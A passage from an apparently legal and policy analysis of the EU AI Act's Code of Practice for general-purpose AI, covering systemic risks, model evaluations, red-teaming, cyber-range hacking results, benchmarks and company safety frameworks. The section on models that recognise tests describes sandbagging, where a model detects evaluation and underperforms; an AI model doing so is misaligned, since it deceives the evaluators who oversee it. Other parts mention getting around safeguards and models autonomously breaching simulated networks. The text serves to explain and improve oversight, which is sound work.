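The images fit none of the four specified risks. They were not weapons or cyberattacks, nobody had lost control of the model, and manipulation in the Code's sense concerns what people believe and do. xAI would have had to identify the risk itself under Measure 2.1. It could easily have done so, since the second draft had expressly mentioned such images under fundamental rights. But xAI could then have argued that the risk wasn't specific to advanced models, because people had been making fake nude pictures with much simpler ones for years.

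The Act's condition about the value chain is also hard to apply to the images, because they mostly spread from user to user on one platform rather than from a model through other companies' products. And if the images came from a separate image model that was not among the most advanced, the safety chapter might not have applied to that model.

Defenders of the short list can point out that another law covered the case, because the DSA already required X to assess the spread of illegal content. But that duty covered the chatbot only because it was part of a very large platform. CDT had warned in March 2025 that the DSA would help only when a model was connected to a platform or search engine of that size. The DSA would not have required a small standalone app that produced the same images to assess this risk.

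The groups that wrote to Virkkunen that month had asked for intimate images and child abuse material to be among the named risks. If the chairs had agreed, xAI would have had to decide before release how much of this risk to accept and which safeguards would keep the risk within that limit. That might not have been enough, because a company can fail to keep to its own limit and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

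## Model evaluations in the Code

Once a provider has identified a systemic risk, it must determine how much its model adds to that risk. The Code's main tool for this is the model evaluation. Companies and AI safety researchers had run such tests for only a few years when the EU made them a legal duty. Lawyers now need information from these tests that researchers did not design them to provide.

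### From the safety papers of 2023 to Article 55

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed testing models for capabilities that could cause extreme harm and for the propensity to use them harmfully. Two of the co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, later helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, which also distinguishes capabilities from propensities.

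Red-teaming came to AI from the armed forces and computer security. A red team looks for flaws in a system by attacking it as a real adversary would. By 2023, AI companies were using red teams to find out whether a model would produce hate speech, discriminate, or help someone build a weapon.

In October 2023, Bas put both methods into a proposal for the trilogues, with draft legal text requiring independent experts to evaluate every frontier model. Bas also wanted evaluators to anticipate what customers might do to a model after release, such as fine-tuning it or building it into a program that acts on its own. Evaluators were to follow standard procedures that left as little as possible to their discretion. Parliament's position of June 2023 had already required providers to involve independent experts in identifying and reducing risks.

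On 7 November, the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed adversarial evaluations of "high-impact" foundation models by internal or qualified external red teams. According to a law firm's summary, Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission would have had to use these evaluations when supervising the models. Article 55(1)(a) of the final Act instead requires the provider to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", which is close to the Spanish proposal.

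The dates are consistent with influence from the safety papers, but the Spanish proposal may instead have drawn on US policy and industry practice. President Biden's executive order, signed eight days earlier, required developers of the largest models to report red-teaming results, and the companies lobbying in Brussels were already red-teaming their models. The evidence that safety researchers influenced the Code is much stronger, since two of the paper's authors helped write it.

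### Benchmarks from the universities

Academic researchers tested models differently. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites as an example HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project that scores models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In one fairness test, the researchers rewrote questions in African American English and checked whether a model's accuracy fell. Rishi Bommasani, one of HELM's lead authors, later became a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group.

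HELM measures fairness as an ordinary quality of a language model, like accuracy, whereas a dangerous-capability test looks for something the model shouldn't be able to do. A benchmark usually averages results over many fixed questions, so a few failures hardly affect the score. A red team looks for the worst result it can get, and one success may be enough to cause concern.

Article 55(1)(a) combines the two approaches in one sentence, although "standardised protocols" and "adversarial testing" are hard to reconcile because a skilled attacker improvises. The Code allows both. Its possible methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and "human uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Providers must also do some open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

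### What the Code requires of a test

The detailed requirements are in Appendix 3 of the safety chapter that the European Commission published in July 2025. They apply to the full risk assessment that a provider must complete before releasing a model. Between full assessments, including during training, the provider can use quicker, automated tests.

The appendix begins with rigour, which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. For example, the provider must run the test enough times and keep the test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. Reproducibility means other researchers can get the same result. These are ordinary standards of experimental science. The glossary also mentions statistical power and blinding, terms that lawyers rarely have to interpret.

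External validity is probably the hardest of the three to achieve. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the same system at its headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The results in Anthropic's offices did not predict the results in the newsroom well, even though the task was the same.

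The next requirement is elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. A test with a clumsy prompt or too little computing time can make a dangerous model look harmless. Under Appendix 3.2, the provider must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and test it with the kinds of tools customers are likely to give it. The provider can fine-tune the model, improve the prompts, allow more time or add "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model plan, use tools and check its work.

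A model's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' practices with Appendix 3.2, reports some use of five-attempt scores in tests on CBRN risks and of flexible computing limits in cyber tests.

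Scaffolding, the software added around a model, can change an evaluation's result. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked models by the cyber threat they posed, then found that cheap added software erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. In the same tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a sibling model tuned for cyber work carried it out. Booz Allen concluded that a model's guardrails work better in some configurations than in others.

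The Code requires separate tests of safeguards. The more a provider relies on a safeguard to justify releasing a model, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against people who try to trick or retrain the model. The provider must then report to the AI Office how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the model when its capabilities are fully drawn out.

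Testers need qualifications and resources. Appendix 3.4 suggests that they have a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal workings. According to the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. That is a long time in a product launch schedule, but short for a study that has to recruit and train human participants.

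### When a provider can do without outsiders

Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, and the recital presents them only as an option, but the Code's drafters went further. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, including the one on outside assessment before release that Ebers criticised. The final chapter has only ten commitments, none specifically about outside evaluators, but Appendix 3.5 still requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model in addition to the provider's own staff.

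There are two exceptions. The provider doesn't need outsiders for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
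- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have completed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider must also know the model well enough that it could have assessed the model itself, so in practice the reference model is usually one of the provider's own.

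The exception to external testing makes sense when outsiders have already tested a company's best model and the company then releases a cheaper, weaker version, because repeating the tests would waste the evaluators' time. It is harder to justify when the reference model dates from before July 2025, because no outsider was required to have tested it. The effect is limited for the most advanced models, since those of late 2026 score far above anything available before July 2025.

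The category seems to have grown during the drafting, since a model can resemble a safe one without being derived from it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for companies and revised it as the Code changed. An earlier version has a heading for "safely derived models", and the August 2025 version has one for "similarly safe or safer models" (METR, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes exempt models as "already proven comparably safe", which makes the condition sound stricter than it is. The provider makes the comparison itself, largely from quick benchmarks, though it has to allow for measurement error and justify the result to the AI Office.

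The second exception applies if the provider looks for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any. The provider must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If the call takes four weeks and the evaluation another four, outside testing takes about two months, so a company that waits until training ends will be tempted to rely on this exception. The AI Office could reasonably decide that such a company didn't start looking early enough.

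The Code requires external evaluations by default, and a provider has to justify any exception. Prović (2025), who works at the AI Office but was expressing a personal view, gives the wrong impression in *From Code to Compliance* by writing that the Code requires them "under specific circumstances".

An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the provider for its finances, operations or management. It can still charge a fee, but a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one AI company would struggle to qualify. After release, providers must give a number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Providers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

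### A company network called Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported an unusually clear result from testing three OpenAI models on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network built for practising attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had moved to cyber ranges because its earlier tests were too easy or too artificial. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began with public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. These were less complex than real attacks and gave little idea of how defenders would respond. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

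The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that its builders also left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find weaknesses that the institute didn't know about. This is a significant improvement in method, since in Booz Allen's tests models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine scored zero on a genuine one in a large piece of production software.

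GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

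Twelve runs are enough to draw a conclusion here because the model succeeded in all of them. If its true success rate were 78% or lower, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be at most about 5%. The true rate is therefore very probably above 78% for this network and under these conditions.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The table shows how far the result helps answer the questions that the Act and the Code raise.

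| Legal question | What the test shows |
| --- | --- |
| Does the model have offensive cyber capabilities? | Yes |
| Is the risk specific to the most advanced models? | Probably, since the older model failed every time |
| Do the provider's safeguards work? | Nothing, because they were off |
| Would the attack succeed against an active defence? | Nothing directly |
| How likely and how severe is the harm? | Only one part of the answer |
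| Has the provider met its duty to use outside evaluators? | At most for cyber offence |

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is valuable for lawyers because, on the level reading of "specific", they need to know how the most advanced models compare with older ones. Tests of a single model can't show this. The institute gave the same task to an older model and two newer ones, and the results differed sharply.

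Switching off the safeguards was also right for this purpose. Under the Code, evaluators should see what a model can do without them, partly because somebody may remove them or steal the model. But a provider that relies on its safeguards to justify a release needs a second test, with the safeguards on and a red team trying to get past them. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states in its abstract that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

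The lack of defenders makes it harder to generalize from the test to real attacks. In an earlier report on its ranges, the AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. A security team might have noticed the intrusion within an hour and disconnected the affected machines. The extra starting access also makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. But a criminal group could add human experts and spend much more than $50. These errors don't neatly cancel out, and nobody can tell from this test alone how the model would do against a large bank.

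Other tests of the same model gave less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels. Both sets of tests show a large improvement, but only one produced perfect scores. A rule that referred to a model's "cyber score" would mean little unless it named the test.

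The Code sets a duty to use outside evaluators, who don't have to be in the EU. AISI is financially independent of OpenAI and clearly has the expertise. But a cyber test doesn't cover biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. The duty also concerns testing before release. A public version of GPT-6.2 Astra was already available when the report appeared, but the publication date doesn't show when the tests took place.

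*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice is sensible even without an estimate of the risk, but a provider following the Code has to produce one.

### Capability is not risk

Measure 3.4 of the Code follows the Act's definition of risk and requires providers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. A capability test provides neither estimate, because it assumes that someone has already decided to attack and has obtained the model.

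Weaker safeguards can increase the damage a model is expected to cause without changing its score on Zero Energy. Suppose 200 criminal groups a year try to use a model to break into company networks, the companies' defences stop 90% of the attacks it helps with, and each successful attack costs €50 million. If the model's safeguards stop 95% of the groups, 10 get its help and one succeeds, so the expected damage is €50 million a year. If the safeguards stop only half of the groups, 100 get help and 10 succeed, so the expected damage is €500 million a year.

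Researchers know that a capability test does not measure risk by itself, and the Code has a separate step, risk modelling, for working out how a capability could lead to harm. The other numbers this step needs are much harder to find. Nobody has a reliable count of the groups that would attempt an attack, and past attacks are a poor guide to what happens when one costs $50. The Code therefore accepts a verbal estimate such as "moderate", or a grid that combines ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact". These estimates reflect how little is known, but they let a provider use a lot of judgement to get from a precise test result to a vague conclusion.

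Some companies avoid the problem by defining their thresholds only in terms of capabilities. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Zero Energy is good evidence on the second condition, but weaker evidence on the first because the network was simulated. The Code relies on the company's safety framework for the separate decision of whether a model at that level is acceptable.

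### A standard at the "forefront"

The Act and the Code both require evaluations to reflect the "state of the art", a phrase that engineers, lawyers and AI researchers use differently. In product safety, it usually means established good practice. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, notes that the state of the art isn't necessarily the most technologically advanced solution. In machine learning, the phrase means the best result achieved to date, even if that result is only a week old.

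The Code's glossary adopts the researchers' position. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers accept as the best methods. A provider must therefore go beyond the methods that providers already accept, but the glossary doesn't name any that would qualify. Article 55 makes this harder by also requiring "standardised" protocols, because a method is often no longer at the forefront by the time it becomes standard.

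The required method for evaluating cyber offence has already changed since the Code was published. In July 2025, a good set of capture-the-flag puzzles might have been enough. After Zero Energy, a provider that used only puzzles would struggle to defend its choice. But a small provider can't easily build a network like AISI's, and the institute has no duty to lend it. The Code recommends sharing methods and infrastructure, and small companies can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

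The flexible wording is probably better than a list of approved tests, which would be clearer but would go out of date quickly and lead developers to train their models to pass the tests. The drawback is that a provider learns whether its tests were good enough only when the AI Office objects. Providers must at least be able to explain, on request, why they chose a particular method.

### Models that recognise a test

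EU product law assumes that a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in use. Volkswagen violated this assumption by programming its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected an official test. Without being programmed to, a language model may learn during training to detect signs of an evaluation, such as an implausible scenario, and behave differently.

The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing, which researchers call "sandbagging". Providers must use methods that reduce this risk, and the Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the capabilities that may contribute to systemic risk.

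Evaluators have some reasonable countermeasures against sandbagging on capability tests. They can fine-tune the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that the earlier score was too low. They can also read the model's written reasoning, if it's a fair record of how the model reached its answer. Finally, they can train a model to sandbag (a "model organism") and check whether their tests catch it.

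Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. Evaluators who want to know whether a model would resist being shut down need to see how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested, and retraining the model would change the tendency they want to measure. More realistic tests help, but they can cause real harm if the model has real tools. A perfect record in a test for loss of control is weaker evidence than a perfect record on Zero Energy, because a successful break-in proves the ability, while good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test.

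### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this work providers could do with existing tests. It compared six well-known benchmarks with the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. The benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total, on subjects ranging from school and professional exams to common sense and social stereotypes.

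The researchers had experts label a sample of 597 questions by what each one tested. They then had three language models do the same and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, to label all the questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

Most of the relevant questions concerned false statements, bias or unreliable performance. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research. The researchers also grouped the results by the Code's four specified risks:

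| Risk | Coverage reported | Questions on the central ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

The percentages are less informative than they look. Prandi and colleagues count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, which make up nearly all of the 88.2%. They also add up the categories, so one question can count twice. Only about 0.3% of the questions test manipulation itself. Similarly, most of the figure for loss of control comes from 813 questions on misalignment, which the researchers note mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

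The count for MMLU, the largest benchmark, is also a problem. It is given as 115,700 questions, but the test usually called MMLU has about 16,000. The larger number exactly matches the full download, which includes 99,842 practice questions from other datasets that nobody uses to score models. If the researchers included these, about half of their corpus isn't part of any of the six benchmarks. This would distort the raw totals, but the finding that no questions covered self-replication would still hold.

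The study shows convincingly that a provider can't meet the Code with popular general benchmarks. It doesn't support the researchers' broader suggestion that developers are "flying blind". They left out coding tests, which are relevant to cyber offence and automated research, and a biosecurity test that, by their own survey, both OpenAI and Anthropic used. They also left out the companies' internal tests. Counting questions is also a poor way to compare methods, since twelve runs on Zero Energy are better evidence of hacking ability than thousands of multiple-choice questions would be.

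*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the Code's safety measures with what companies do. The two kinds of study complement each other, because companies may run tests that are missing from public benchmarks, which may in turn cover risks that companies don't test.

### A Zero Energy for discrimination

The final Code lists fourteen capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, but *Bench-2-CoP*, by Prandi and colleagues, uses thirteen. It omits the item covering capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". This matters for rights lawyers because the study can't show whether anybody tests for such capabilities.

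They did find many questions about bias, but 96% of them came from one benchmark, BBQ. A typical BBQ question describes two people, such as an old man and a young one, and asks which of them is bad with technology, without giving enough information to tell. A model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype. The benchmark covers nine characteristics, including age and race, from a mainly Western point of view, and rarely combines them. It tests carefully for stereotypes, but it's a poor predictor of discrimination in hiring.

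A closer equivalent to Zero Energy would put the model inside realistic recruitment software and have it rank thousands of CVs, some identical except for a name or another sign of origin. The test would cover several EU languages and groups that often face discrimination in Europe, such as Roma. The evaluators would have older models rank the same CVs, because the Act's definition depends on that comparison. Ideally, human recruiters would rank them too.

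This would need far more data than the cyber range. Suppose the software shortlists 50% of applicants from one group and 47% of equally qualified applicants from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 4,300 CVs from each group, or fewer if they compared matched pairs. They could not reliably detect a gap this small in twelve runs, even though it would affect tens of thousands of people across a million applicants.

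Elicitation would also differ. For cyberattacks, evaluators look for the most a model can do in expert hands, but for hiring they would want to see how it responds to the prompts that recruitment companies write. Appendix 3.2 already allows for this, since it requires providers to match elicitation to the expected use as well as to the skill of attackers. The appendix on teams calls for people who know the risk, so a specialist in discrimination with three years' experience could qualify.

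A lawyer would still have to interpret the result, because a difference in shortlisting isn't automatically unlawful, whereas everyone can agree that a network has been broken into. EU law lets an employer justify some rules that indirectly disadvantage one group, and it sets no fixed percentage at which a difference becomes discrimination. It would be even harder to decide what evaluators should count for privacy or freedom of expression. These are reasons not to expect a single pass mark, but they don't make the measurement useless, since the score on Zero Energy also has to be interpreted before it becomes an estimate of risk.

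AISI built its recent cyber ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which knows how real networks fail. Evaluators testing models for hiring discrimination would similarly need a partner that knows how employers treat applicants. EU law requires every member state to have an equality body that helps victims of discrimination, and these bodies would be the obvious first choice.

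## Company safety frameworks as a legal duty

Providers that sign the Code use a Safety and Security Framework to decide whether to release a model, for example when an evaluation shows that it can break into a company's network. The framework is a written policy that sets limits for each systemic risk and links them to safeguards. AI companies had been writing such policies voluntarily since 2023.

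### From company promises to the Code

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI's framework followed that December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Prović summarises as pledges to test models before release, invest in safety research, and stop development if they could not ensure safety. Nobody outside the companies supervised these pledges.

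The company frameworks are a foundation for the Code, but there is little sign of them in the EU AI Act, even though GovAI calls them a foundation for it. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention a framework, and Recital 114 only gives "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes" as an example of how to do so.

The link to the Code is much better documented. Prović writes that the Code's framework mirrors the policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but is more specific. Stelling and colleagues looked for precedents for the safety measures in an earlier version of the Code, which had 16 safety commitments. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents. These passages show what companies had written down, which may differ from what they did.

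| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | The Code, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the limits | The company | The company | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office |
| If the safeguards are inadequate | Pause development and deployment | Stop development | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Who can enforce this | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The Commission, through the duties in the Act |

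Companies now also adapt their policies to the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on existing company policies. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code.

### One model's way through the cycle

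The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a provider to have a safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. During training, the provider runs quick tests at "trigger points", which it can define by time or by the amount of compute used.

Before release, the provider carries out a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, which must include cyber offence, and then writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital's computers. To analyse the risk, it gathers outside information, evaluates the model, works out how the scenario could happen, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

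The provider then compares the results with its "systemic risk tiers". A provider might put a model in tier 1 if it helps experts find flaws faster, in tier 2 if it can break into weakly defended networks alone, and in tier 3 if it can do the same to well-defended ones. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and to refer to capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the provider always has to plan for a riskier model than its current one. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

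Because tests can miss things, the provider has to add a safety margin. If tier 3 means success in half of all attempts, the provider might act as soon as a model succeeds in 30%. The margin must allow for weak testing, for later improvements in the model, and for people getting around the safeguards.

If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development as well as release.

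The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must state why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look at the behaviour behind a score. For its most capable models, the provider normally updates the report at least every six months. It reviews the framework every year, or sooner if something important changes.

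The public sees much less, because providers publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that several members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, accused the Commission of allowing public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute. They also said the final text contained weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk.

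### What the lawyers borrowed from other industries

Much of this cycle resembles risk management at a bank or a chemical plant. Lawyers working on AI safety helped bring such methods to AI companies. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, both then at GovAI, reviewed techniques from other safety-critical industries. One was bow-tie analysis, which diagrams a dangerous event with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers in between. Another was the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity that the Code accepts for risk estimates.

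In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished limits on what a model can do from limits on how much harm it may cause. A capability limit might require that a model can't break into a well-defended network unaided, while a harm limit might require that it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an attack costing €1 billion. They thought harm limits were better in principle but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies use them to help set capability limits and rely mainly on the capability limits when making decisions.

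The Code adopted only part of this advice. Providers' tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include risk estimates. Providers have to justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable, but they don't have to specify how much harm would be too much.

Anderljung became a vice-chair of the group on internal governance, so he could bring this work directly to the Code. But risk matrices and similar tools are standard in many industries, and other participants could easily have suggested them. The borrowing is clearest in the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for what.

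### Commitment 8 and four responsibilities

Banks often organise risk management in "three lines" under the board's supervision. The people who take risks in their daily work manage them, a separate risk department supports and checks those people, and internal auditors examine whether the arrangement works. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applied this model to AI companies, and Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility in nearly the same way.

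| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it in the Code's model arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including through risk assessments | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
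| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangement is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to read these rules. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which contains the four responsibilities, because the Commission thinks that measure most needs clarification. It deals more briefly with Measure 8.2, on staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3, on "a healthy risk culture".

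The report interprets these management rules as a lawyer would a statute, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words (literal interpretation), the surrounding text and related law (systematic interpretation), and the purpose of the rule (teleological interpretation). It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality, which limits burdens to what is needed, and *effet utile*, which favours a reading that gives a rule practical effect. The report then notes how the measures reflect practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for providers and a checklist for Measure 8.1.

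Suppose a large provider's head of research is also the executive who monitors systemic risk. On a literal reading, this doesn't automatically breach Measure 8.1, whose basic duty is to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them "as suitable". The rule that the monitoring executive must not also run research belongs to a model arrangement, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply. This company loses that presumption but may still be able to show that it complies in another way.

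The company's position is weaker when the measure is read in context. Measure 8.3 mentions "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk, so the drafters evidently wanted some separation even outside the model arrangement. The purpose of monitoring also supports separation, because people who check their own decisions are unlikely to catch their mistakes. A large company would therefore need a very good explanation for lacking it. For a small company, proportionality matters more, and under the Code's model arrangement a company need only give the monitoring task to an individual in senior management.

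"Culture" is harder to interpret in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leadership and incentives affect how risk policies operate in practice. An official can check whether a risk committee exists, but it is much harder to find out whether the committee has ever stopped a launch. The Code suggests some indicators, including whether staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and whether the company retaliates against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

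That last indicator is weaker than it sounds, because the Code lists it only as an example. Prović points out that earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions, and that the EU directive the final text refers to probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States. The chairs of the safety groups also saw this gap, and in their European Commission statement of July 2025 they asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel that whistleblowers could use anonymously.

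### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The four responsibilities determine who manages a risk inside the company, and the company also proposes how much risk is acceptable. It submits its framework to the AI Office within five business days of "confirming" it, which the Code's glossary defines as approving it through the company's own procedure. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve these risk limits before release.

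A fundamental-rights lawyer would instead start with the Charter's test of necessity and proportionality, which mainly protects the person whose right is at stake. That person can demand a justification however small the overall risk is. In the Code's recitals, "proportionality" means that scrutiny and paperwork should match the size of the risk, which mostly protects the provider from excessive work.

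The two approaches can lead to different results in hiring. Suppose a provider has accepted that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, and sets a limit of four percentage points on the gap between how often two equally qualified groups are shortlisted. Its tests find a gap of three points, so the risk is acceptable. Suppose also that cheap extra training would reduce the gap to one point, which would put 20,000 more people on shortlists for every million applicants from the disadvantaged group. A lawyer applying the Charter's test of necessity would ask why the provider had not done the extra training. The Code's acceptance test doesn't require an explanation, because the safeguards are meant to make the risk acceptable and it already is.

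Others besides rights lawyers would find this odd. British workplace safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if the remaining risk is small. In aviation, the authorities set the target themselves. Under European rules for large aircraft, a system failure that would cause a catastrophe should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

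The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Nobody has data on AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of control comparable to aviation authorities' decades of accident data, so any figure the AI Office chose in 2025 would have been close to a guess. The provider knows its model best, and once it has written down its limits, officials can check its conduct against them. Following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance, so the Commission can still find a limit too lax.

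The Charter's test is also difficult to apply when a provider releases a model. The Charter binds private companies only in part, and in the hiring case the employer, rather than the provider, rejects the applicant. For biological weapons, the risk is a small chance of harm to a great many people, and the provider limits no identifiable person's right, so some judgement about acceptable risk is unavoidable.

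Critics object more to how hard providers' judgements are to see than to the use of judgement itself. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers make value choices that look like technical ones. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able but unwilling. OpenAI thereby chose to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than missing one. It also released the model although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena considers both choices defensible but wants them to be recognisable as choices. Under this proposal, the AI Office would publish a list of the steps at which such judgements arise, and each provider would have to explain its decision at each one.

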